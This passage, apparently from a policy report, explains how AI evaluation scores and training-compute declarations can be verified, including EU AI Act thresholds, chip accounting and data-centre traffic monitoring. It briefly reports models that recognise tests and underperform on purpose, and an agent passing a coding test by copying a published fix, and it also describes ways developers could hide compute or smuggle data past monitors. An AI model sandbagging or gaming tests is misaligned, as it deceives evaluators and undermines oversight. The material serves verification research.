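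Both systems prove calculations in whole numbers, but models normally use decimals, which the computer rounds after each step. The rounded result depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, so the same model can give different answers on different equipment. A proof needs one exact answer, so the developer must first convert the model to whole numbers.

The conversion changes the model. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On the two Qwen3 models, scores for general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Ticong reports that when researchers generated 192 replies in the ordinary way, none matched the top choices of FlashProve's integer model at every position. This is not surprising, because if the two disagreed independently on 7% of tokens, a 100-token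 reply would match completely less than once in a thousand attempts. A proven safety score therefore applies to the integer version, and a developer that serves the ordinary version has to show that the difference doesn't matter. Song (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026) is trying to prove replies from ordinary services directly, but his most complete proofs so far are for small models.

The reader also has to trust the program that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, software for verifying mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. Those proofs don't automatically cover the fast checking program that most people would use, and the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, its Lean version and its working code agree. The code is public, so others can check it for mistakes. The start-up Attestable reports speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second with another model but hasn't published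 its code, according to Infobae.

Methods that need less computation give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a design in which the developer commits to its calculation and reveals only a sample of it. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12, but each check exposes the weights in the sample.

### Testing on the developer's premises

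A verifier can avoid most of this technology by taking the questions to the developer's offices and running the test there. This works with a model of any size and conversations of any length, and the developer doesn't have to rewrite its software. Unlike an enclave with a fixed test program, a verifier on site can also investigate a strange answer by rewording the question, reading the model's reasoning or asking an engineer what happened.

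The developer's computers run the model and receive the questions, so the developer could load a different model from the one it reports or keep a copy of every prompt. The verifier can ask for a hash of the weights, but the developer's machine calculates it and could return a false one. The verifier can also bring a separate computer to store the questions and score the answers, so that the developer sees only the questions used.

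The verifier can split its questions at random and use only half of them on site, so that it can check for leaks later. If the developer's next model scores 85% on the used half and 70% on the unused half, the used questions have probably leaked.

| Method | Who learns a secret | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Record signed by the developer | Nobody outside the developer | The developer's account of the test |
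| Test on the developer's premises | The developer sees the questions | That the developer ran the right model and kept no copies; the verifier's report |
| Enclave | Neither side | The chip manufacturer, whoever controls the machine, and the software inside |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer sees the questions | The mathematics, the checking program, and that the integer version behaves like the real one |

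For the most advanced models, an on-site test by a competent verifier is probably the most informative option for now. An enclave could complement it by running a fixed set of secret questions. Zero-knowledge proofs suit short tests with simple answers, at least until they can handle longer texts.

### From a true score to a safe model

Even if one of these methods works perfectly and everyone accepts that a model scored 34% on a hacking test, how reassuring that score is depends partly on how the tester counted successes. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) cites an agent that completed about 97% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only about 34% three times in a row. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every attempt would produce both figures, since 1 − 0.3³ is 97.3% and 0.7³ is 34.3%. A company that wants a dependable assistant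 should look at the lower figure, but a hospital worried about hackers should look at the higher one, because a hacker can keep trying.

Testers also need skill to draw out a model's full ability. The set-up can matter a lot. GPT-6 Astra got very different ARC-AGI-3 scores with two harnesses, and an enclave would have signed either score. If a tester gives a model poor instructions and no tools, the hardware attestation will accurately record a weak attempt.

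Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is why Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. An enclave hides the questions from the developer but not from the model, which may recognise them as artificial and underperform on purpose. The enclave would then accurately report a score that understates the model's abilities. A verifier might find signs of this in the model's reasoning, but not if the enclave releases only an overall score.

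A test may also fail to capture the risk it is meant to measure. Wattamwar and colleagues give the example of an agent that "fixes" a software fault by copying the published repair from the internet, and so passes a programming test without doing much programming. Similarly, multiple-choice questions about viruses measure knowledge of biology, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. Wasi and colleagues add that a model may respond differently to kinds of prompts that the tests did not cover.

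Finally, a developer can submit only its best results. Singh and colleagues, cited by Trask and colleagues, reported in 2025 that one leading developer had tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published only the best score. Suppose 27 equally good versions take a test on which luck typically moves a score by two points. The best score will be about four points above that version's true level on average, and an enclave could correctly certify it.

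Attestable Audits reduces this problem by sending each result straight to the public log, so a developer can't wait to see the score before deciding whether to publish it. But the developer could still test all 27 versions on its own machines first and bring only the highest-scoring one to the enclave. Keeping the test questions secret makes this less useful, because the developer has to guess what the real test will contain. The verifier can also limit the number of submissions and publish how many each developer has made.

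## Checking a declared amount of training compute

A verifier who doubts a declared amount of training compute has to work from records such as logs, invoices and electricity bills, because repeating the whole training run would be far too expensive.

Developers declare compute mainly because laws use it as a sign of what a model can do. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer then has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Some American laws also set compute thresholds. A developer whose model slightly exceeds a threshold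 therefore has a reason to under-report its compute.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In 2026 the EU postponed several of the AI Act's other duties but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

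A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run begins. It also expects them to keep track of the total afterwards, even once the model is on the market. In the notification, the developer gives the total to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains how it arrived at that figure.

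The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A declared figure near the threshold therefore doesn't establish whether the developer exceeded it. For example, a developer that declares 9.5 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have used 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

### Counting from the model and from the hardware

The Commission lets developers count in either of two ways. To count from the model, they can use the rule of thumb that reproduced Meta's figure for Llama 3.1:

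$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

To count from the hardware, a developer multiplies four numbers:

$$C = N \times H \times U \times L.$$

*N* is the number of chips, *H* is the peak speed of each chip, *U* is the utilisation (the share of that peak the run achieved), and *L* is the length of the run in seconds. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), utilisation is usually between 20% and 60% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other's results. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it gives the views of outside experts rather than the Commission's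 position.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Counting from the model gives

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 1.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

If the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The run should then take

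$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{18}} = 4.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 52 days. If the developer's logs show a run of about that length, the two counts agree.

The same check works on Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips would have needed about 68 days. This is plausible, since Erben and colleagues say the largest runs usually last two to four months.

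The two counts rarely match exactly. For 23 models with enough public information to calculate both, Erben and colleagues found that the counts differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. In earlier work they cite, researchers had to guess some of the inputs and found differences of up to a factor of two. Some of the gap arises because the six-operations rule ignores the extra work of handling long texts. For Llama 3.1, this made a difference of only about 6%, because Meta used very long texts for just 5% of the training.

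### What an electricity record can rule out

If each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the cluster draws 14 megawatts and uses about 17.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity over 52 days.

Now suppose that the developer declares only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put the model below the EU threshold. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would have taken 26 days and used 8.75 GWh, half of what the electricity record shows. The declaration fits the record only if utilisation was

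$$\frac{9 \times 10^{24}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 4.5 \times 10^{6}} = 20\%.$$

A utilisation of 20% is at the bottom of the usual range, so the record doesn't prove that the declaration is false, but the verifier can ask why utilisation was so low. A company paying for 10,000 chips would normally notice that it was getting half the work it could expect from them, and its engineers would have discussed the problem. Chips that spend more time waiting also tend to draw less power, so a run at 20% utilisation would probably have used less than 17.5 GWh over the same period.

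To halve the declared total, the developer would also have to change the figure calculated from the model's parameters and training tokens. It would have to claim either 100 billion parameters instead of 200 billion, or 7.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. If the developer has released the weights, anyone can count the parameters. The training logs should also show the speed of the run, which is about 3.3 million tokens per second for 15 trillion tokens in 52 days.

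An electricity record of 17.5 GWh alone is consistent with anything from 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilisation to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 60%. It would expose a developer that declared a tenth of its true compute, but might not expose one that declared half.

A verifier also needs to know which number format the developer used. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its format, so *H* must be the peak speed for the format used. Suppose the developer trained the same model with 8-bit numbers, at 40% of a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵. The run would take 26 days and use about 8.75 GWh. If the developer calculated its total using the 16-bit peak, it would declare 9 × 10²⁴, which is half the true figure but would still match the electricity record.

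### What belongs in the count

A developer and a verifier who agree on every record can still reach different totals if they disagree about which computing counts. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count computing that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total.

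| Type of computing | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Leave out if people only learned lessons from them | Leave out |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Distillation from a larger model | Leave out the larger model's training | Leave out the larger model's training, but count its work during distillation |
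| Reinforcement learning | Count, but leave out the training of separate models that score answers | Count, including the attempts the model makes in order to learn |
| Combining existing models | Count the training of all the combined weights | Often count only the largest, if they become parts of a mixture-of-experts model |

**Failed runs.** Failed experiments are left out because their lessons help developers in much the same way as published research does. But a developer decides what to call an experiment. Suppose training goes wrong on day 30 and the engineers return to a checkpoint from day 25. On the example cluster, the five lost days represent about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer can probably leave these out because they contributed nothing to the final weights, but they will still appear in the hardware logs and the electricity bill. A dishonest developer could explain away a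 larger gap between declared and logged compute by claiming to have lost more days. The saved checkpoints would help a verifier tell which days led to the final model.

**Synthetic data.** Developers often train models on text that another model has written. Suppose a 200-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating all 10 trillion takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the main training run took 8 × 10²⁴, the Commission's rules would count both, and the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would put the model over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would leave out the 4 × 10²⁴ because they regard generating reusable data as closer to compiling a dataset than to training, though they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

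The Commission also leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Read literally, this exclusion would let the developer in the example get back under the threshold by publishing its trillion tokens, even though doing so wouldn't make the model any less capable.

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. If the larger model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the smaller one took 2 × 10²⁴, the smaller one may stay well below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from the larger. But counting the larger model's training in full would add the same 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the total of every model distilled from it, and the smaller model's developer may not know that figure.

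In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and producing those attempts can take most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. A count that covered only the training step would leave out more than 99% of the total.

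Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them on each token. For Llama 4 Maverick, entering all 400 billion parameters into the six-operations rule, instead of the 17 billion active ones, gives a total about 24 times too high. When a developer hasn't released the weights, a verifier has to ask how many parameters are active.

Developers can also build a mixture-of-experts model from models they have already trained. If they combine ten models that took 10²⁵ FLOP each, the total under the Commission's rule appears to be at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, plus the compute used for any further training, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. Their total would be 10²⁵ FLOP plus that further compute. They admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly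 smaller ones.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Freshfields explains. For a model that took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit is 6 × 10²⁴. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune this model would take on the duties if it couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, but not if the original developer had published it. If the original developer had understated its compute, the company would be using a limit that is too low.

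A declaration would be easier to check if it gave the compute for each category separately, since people can reasonably disagree about several of these categories. A verifier could then recalculate the total under different rules, and wouldn't mistake a disagreement about definitions for a false figure.

### The Joint Research Centre study on verification

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both counts, one from the model and one from the hardware. Regulators could then compare them and ask for the underlying numbers if the two differed. Regulators could also make their own estimate, for instance from the energy used in training. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible because the AI Act already requires developers to document their training and lets the Commission request information.

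The study gives a difference of more than ten times as an example of an implausible mismatch, which would be evidence that the developer had broken the rules. A tenfold threshold would be far too generous. The developer in the earlier example got below the line by declaring half its compute, and one that used 9 × 10²⁵ could declare 9.5 × 10²⁴ and still be within the tenfold limit. Regulators could reasonably ask for an explanation whenever the counts differ by more than about 1.5 times, while accepting that many explanations will be innocent.

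The study's proposal to average the two counts also seems unwise. Its main text uses the geometric mean, the square root of their product, while an annex uses the harmonic mean. Suppose a developer reports an accurate count of 1.8 × 10²⁵ based on the hardware and a false count of 5 × 10²⁴ based on the model. The geometric mean is 9.5 × 10²⁴ and the harmonic mean is 7.8 × 10²⁴, so either would put the model below the threshold. It would be better to use the higher count until the developer explains the difference.

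A more basic weakness, which Erben and colleagues acknowledge, is that both counts come from the developer. A developer that invents a token count can also invent a utilisation rate to match. Comparing the counts is a good way to catch mistakes and careless lies, but catching a developer that lies carefully requires evidence from another party.

The study suggests comparing a model's benchmark scores with its declared compute. A model that performs far better than others of its size might have had more training than its developer declared. It might also have had better data or learned from a larger model, so an unusually good score justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the declaration is false. The study also recommends protecting whistleblowers, who could explain a discrepancy that no outsider would understand.

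### Who controls the records

The best evidence comes from people who have no reason to help the developer and would find it hard to alter the record unnoticed.

| Evidence | Who controls it | How easily the developer could alter it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | The developer | Easily, unless an outside service timestamped them during the run | Whether the developer recorded the run honestly |
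| Invoices for chips or cloud services | The developer and the seller | With difficulty, if the seller sends its own copy | How the developer used what it bought |
| Cloud provider records | The cloud provider | With difficulty, unless the two companies are closely linked | How much of the work was training |
| Power data | The electricity supplier or data centre operator | With difficulty, if the supplier sends the readings | Which work used the electricity |
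| Outside estimates | Independent researchers | Not directly, but it can withhold or distort the inputs | The exact figure, since margins are wide |

Logs are the most detailed of these records and the easiest to falsify. They also become hard to manage on the largest clusters. With 100,000 chips, a hardware component fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest letting developers submit averages rather than a log for every chip. This is sensible for routine reporting, but the developer should keep the full logs so that a verifier can recalculate the averages for a few randomly chosen days.

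Cloud companies record their customers' usage for billing and performance monitoring. If a customer rented 10,000 closely connected chips for 52 days, it probably carried out a large training run. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and a likely utilisation rate gives an upper limit on the run's size. Erben and colleagues note that cloud companies already collect much of this information. But a developer might split a run across several providers, each of which would see only part of it.

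The AI Act doesn't clearly give regulators a right to these records, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The study therefore considers a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud providers to supply the records. The provider should send them straight to the verifier, because a developer could alter a cloud bill before passing it on, a weakness shared by the documents EY got from Wirecard.

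An independent source is harder to find when a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, or when its cloud provider is also a major investor. An electricity supplier is more likely to be independent, but its meter may cover a whole site where some chips train models and others answer customers' questions or run experiments.

A dishonest developer's best option is probably to lie about how much of the cluster was used for training. It could say that half the cluster was serving customers during the 52 days. Genuine invoices, cloud records and meter readings would all be consistent with that claim, because only the developer's own records show how the work was divided between jobs. A verifier could check the claim against the company's sales, since customers usually pay by the token. If 5,000 chips were serving customers for seven weeks, the company should have billed for roughly as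 many tokens as those chips could produce, or be able to show who used the tokens for free.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes having chips occasionally save part of the model they are training, which would give an inspector a record the developer didn't write. Erben and colleagues say the technology for this kind of end-to-end check doesn't exist yet.

Outside estimates are useful because researchers can make them without the developer's permission, by combining public information about the company's chips and the length of the run with a typical utilisation rate. But if researchers can only narrow utilisation to between 20% and 60%, their highest estimate will be three times their lowest, even before they account for uncertainty about the number of chips. That is too imprecise to show whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

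### Where compute has become a weaker guide

Declaring a correct compute figure is worthwhile only if compute is a useful indicator of something about the model. The case for using it as one is strongest for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Data on 231 language models, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, show that training runs using more compute generally produced models that predicted text better. Compute is less closely linked to how well a model performs any particular skill.

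Later training can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. In one experiment the study cites, researchers raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. That 2% increase would fall well within the Commission's 30% margin of error. Training methods also keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability.

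Some models now do better by working longer on each answer. This extra computing happens after training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold. Two customers could get quite different abilities from the same model, with the same declared training compute, because one paid for more thinking time.

Because of these changes, a fixed threshold captures older or less impressive models and misses smaller ones that stand out. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the existing threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported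 that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

A higher threshold would save regulators some work but do nothing about capable small models. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it isn't among the most advanced. Both decisions depend on what the model can do, so the Commission would need reliable test results as well as a reliable compute figure.

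## Checking that no compute use has been left out

A verifier could confirm every figure in a developer's declaration and still miss a training run that the developer never declared. The electricity bills and logs for one cluster do not show whether the developer also used a second cluster in another country.

Nuclear inspectors check separately whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects their civilian nuclear sites. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the country says it is, in the stated amounts, and complete if the country has no other nuclear material.

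For its first few decades the agency mostly checked whether countries' declarations were correct. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly to check declared material. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the countries that accept it, so that they can also look for undeclared material.

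### Material accounting, and what chips have in common with plutonium

Inspectors begin with material accounting, which works like a stock check in a warehouse:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg, it should end with 530 kg. If inspectors measure 527 kg, they need to explain the missing 3 kg. Measurement error makes this difficult at large plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb.

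Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera records who has moved what. If both are intact, inspectors can rely on their previous measurement instead of repeating it.

Some nuclear safeguards should work better for AI chips than for plutonium. Chips have serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly, and cameras could show whether any had left the building. New chips also depend on very few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

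Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it has been used for. A chip could stay in its rack all year, serve customers in the daytime and train an undeclared model at night. Unlike plutonium separation, a training run leaves no physical residue for inspectors to sample, and its product is a file that anyone can copy. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times.

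Inspectors would therefore have to account for how the chips were used over time, as well as for the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre records what its chips did, lets a verifier check the records, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

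The unexplained share of chip time has to be very small. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and can explain 97% of their time over a year. At 40% utilisation, the other 3% is enough for about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as were used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Shavit's 2023 proposal has chips keep part of this register themselves. It works as follows:

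1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. It hashes the copy and stores the hash where only the firmware can write. In Shavit's example this happens about once every ten days. If the timing were predictable, the developer could load innocent weights just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run. This contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints saved along the way.
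3. An inspector chooses chips at random from a register of who owns each one. The inspector confirms the serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must supply a transcript of the run that produced it. At first it hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real files into a "trusted cluster", a set of isolated computers that both sides have accepted.
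5. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If the developer's later checkpoint is $W_{i+k}$ and the repeat gives $W'_{i+k}$, the segment passes when $\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon$. The small tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for differences in rounding.
6. Once satisfied that the transcript is genuine, the verifier uses it to check the rule in question, such as a limit on training compute.

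Steps 3 and 4 check that the declaration is complete. If a developer leaves out a run, the chips that carried it out will hold hashes that don't correspond to any declared transcript.

An inspector can check a sample of chips rather than all of them, because a large run uses many. Suppose an owner has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the limit on a training run is about 10²⁵ operations. Shavit calculates that inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. If the limit were the size of GPT-3's training run, about 3 × 10²³ operations, the inspector would need to check about 24,300 chips a year. These figures apply only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a hash stored before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

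Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors worldwide could catch runs of 10²⁵ operations, assuming there were 10 million chips. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed if those chips were as powerful as the ones Shavit assumed.

Nobody has built Shavit's scheme. It needs firmware that records weights and hardware that stops owners from replacing that firmware, and many chips already in use lack suitable security features. The same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no reliable way to distinguish it from training. He would therefore exempt some chips, which a dishonest owner would presumably want to use for hidden training.

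### How much 300 random checks can find

If 1% of the segments in a transcript are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

This doesn't depend on whether the transcript has 10,000 segments or a million. It assumes that a false segment always fails when the verifier repeats it, and that the developer committed to the whole transcript before learning which segments the verifier would choose.

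Repeating 300 of 10,000 segments takes 3% of the original computing. For a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, that is 5.4 × 10²³, more than all of GPT-3's training took, so the trusted cluster would have to be large. If the run were cut into 100,000 shorter segments, repeating 300 would take only 0.3%, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, their weights alone would fill about 81 petabytes.

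*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to avoid storing every checkpoint. The developer publishes a single hash that covers all the checkpoints from one pass through the training data, and keeps only the segments drawn for checking. It can delete the others because the hash already commits it to their contents.

Random checks are much worse at finding a single false segment. Suppose a developer trained its model for a week on undeclared data, then presented the resulting change in weights as one ordinary segment between two checkpoints. If that is the only false segment among 10,000, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of finding it. Checking the segments with the largest weight changes first would help. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit fine-tuning by outside contractors, the original 2021 version of proof of learning did this.

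### Proof of learning after 2021

Steps 2 and 5 of Shavit's scheme are based on proof of learning, which was invented to settle disputes over who owned a model. The real developer would have a record of the training, while a thief would have only the finished weights and would find it too expensive to fake a convincing record.

Checking compliance is harder because the developer knows the true training history and wants to present a slightly different one. It may be willing to spend more on the deception than it spent on the original training. Researchers also showed that people could forge the records used in early versions.

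Later versions have stricter requirements. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) requires the method to withstand anyone with a feasible amount of computing power, and requires the developer to commit to the order of its data in advance. Because the developer must make this commitment before it knows the final weights, a false training history that leads to those weights is much harder to find. The method doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, because much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

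*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the problem of a single false segment. Liu and Sharma's software adds a small mathematical summary of the weights to a signed chain at every training step. They prove that any change that leaves the summary intact must alter many weights, so there are more altered weights for an occasional re-run to detect.

Liu and Sharma built this system and tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. For a $100 million training run, a 19% slowdown would be a considerable expense. The fast version also assumes that the developer can't reverse-engineer or imitate deliberately obscured software running on the developer's own machines. That may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, which Liu and Sharma had in mind, but a government would probably want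 stronger protection.

These methods can show that a developer left nothing out of a particular model's history. To show that the developer didn't train another model elsewhere, a verifier also needs evidence about the chips.

### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six sources of evidence for detecting undeclared compute use, which they call layers. They consider activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and treat undeclared work in known data centres and undeclared data centres as separate problems.

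| Layer | What it could catch alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A chip running a model or program that its owner didn't declare | The chip's makers may have compromised it, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
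| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running | More computing than the declared work explains | Needs trusted clusters and better estimates of how much power the work should use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about and reports | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Depends on how well people lie |
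| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and orders | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues believe that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Only the layers that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

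Several imperfect layers of verification can be strong together if their failures are unrelated. But taps and sensors work only where somebody has installed them, and many older chips have no suitable security features. A secret building full of older chips would therefore evade all three technical layers.

The sensor layer also looks weaker than it did in 2025. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden work a perfect, tamper-proof power meter would fail to rule out. That depends on the energy used per operation, which varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and the numbers being multiplied. An operator who does the declared work efficiently can use the energy saved for hidden work.

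Calculations based on measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips give a cautious upper limit on the hidden work that a meter alone might miss, equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. In one schedule constructed for the analysis, hidden work reached 41%. With further restrictions, including re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

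Even 5.9% is a lot of computing on a large cluster. If the same limit applied to 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it would allow about 1.9 × 10²⁶ undeclared operations a year, almost five times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The calculation is also valid only if the declared work really happened, so a verifier would have to check that separately.

### Recording everything that leaves the building

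Some of the 2026 proposals focus on a data centre's connections to the outside world, because a developer that secretly trains a model there normally has to get the model or its answers out of the building to benefit from them.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the traffic itself. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the developer to load the matching data into a secure facility, which compares it with the declared work. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

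The device also rewrites unused fields in the traffic and changes the traffic's timing, because someone could hide messages in either. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A glass splitter sends the same signal, containing the hashes, to both sides, so the developer can recompute each hash and confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else.

Someone could still hide information in a model's answers, since there are usually many acceptable ways to word a reply. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a limit on this. The verifier chooses an answer at random and has the declared computation repeated on the same input, in a way that keeps the developer's secrets. If the repeat predicts a token with probability *p*, that token can carry about

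$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}$$

of unexplained information. A perfectly predicted token carries none.

Suppose a data centre sends out a million tokens a second, and the repeat gives each one a probability of 99%. Each token then carries about 0.0145 bits. At that rate, smuggling out the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model, at 16 bits per parameter, would take about 14 years. At a probability of 50%, it would take 75 days. Even at 99%, a page of text could be smuggled out in a couple of seconds, so the method is much better at containing a stolen or secret model than at stopping someone from asking it a few questions.

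Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines these ideas into a system for rival governments. Checking takes place inside the monitored data centre, on at least three small, isolated clusters. The country under inspection trusts one of them, the inspecting country trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Each cluster repeats the chosen work, and the system releases a verdict only if all of them agree. The verdict might be only a list of the hashes that failed.

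A memory error or a fault in the checking software could make a check fail even if nobody cheated. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. At a million checks a day, one fault per million checks would produce a false alarm every day. Without an agreed way to investigate these alarms, the two governments would either ignore real violations or accuse each other constantly.

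Much of the design is still uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, and some of it, such as engineers' remote sessions, has nothing to do with running a model. The more traffic verifiers can't account for by re-running the work, the more easily a developer could hide undeclared compute use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it trained a model as declared without loading the model onto anyone else's computer. Until recently, researchers considered this hopeless for large models. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such a proof would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

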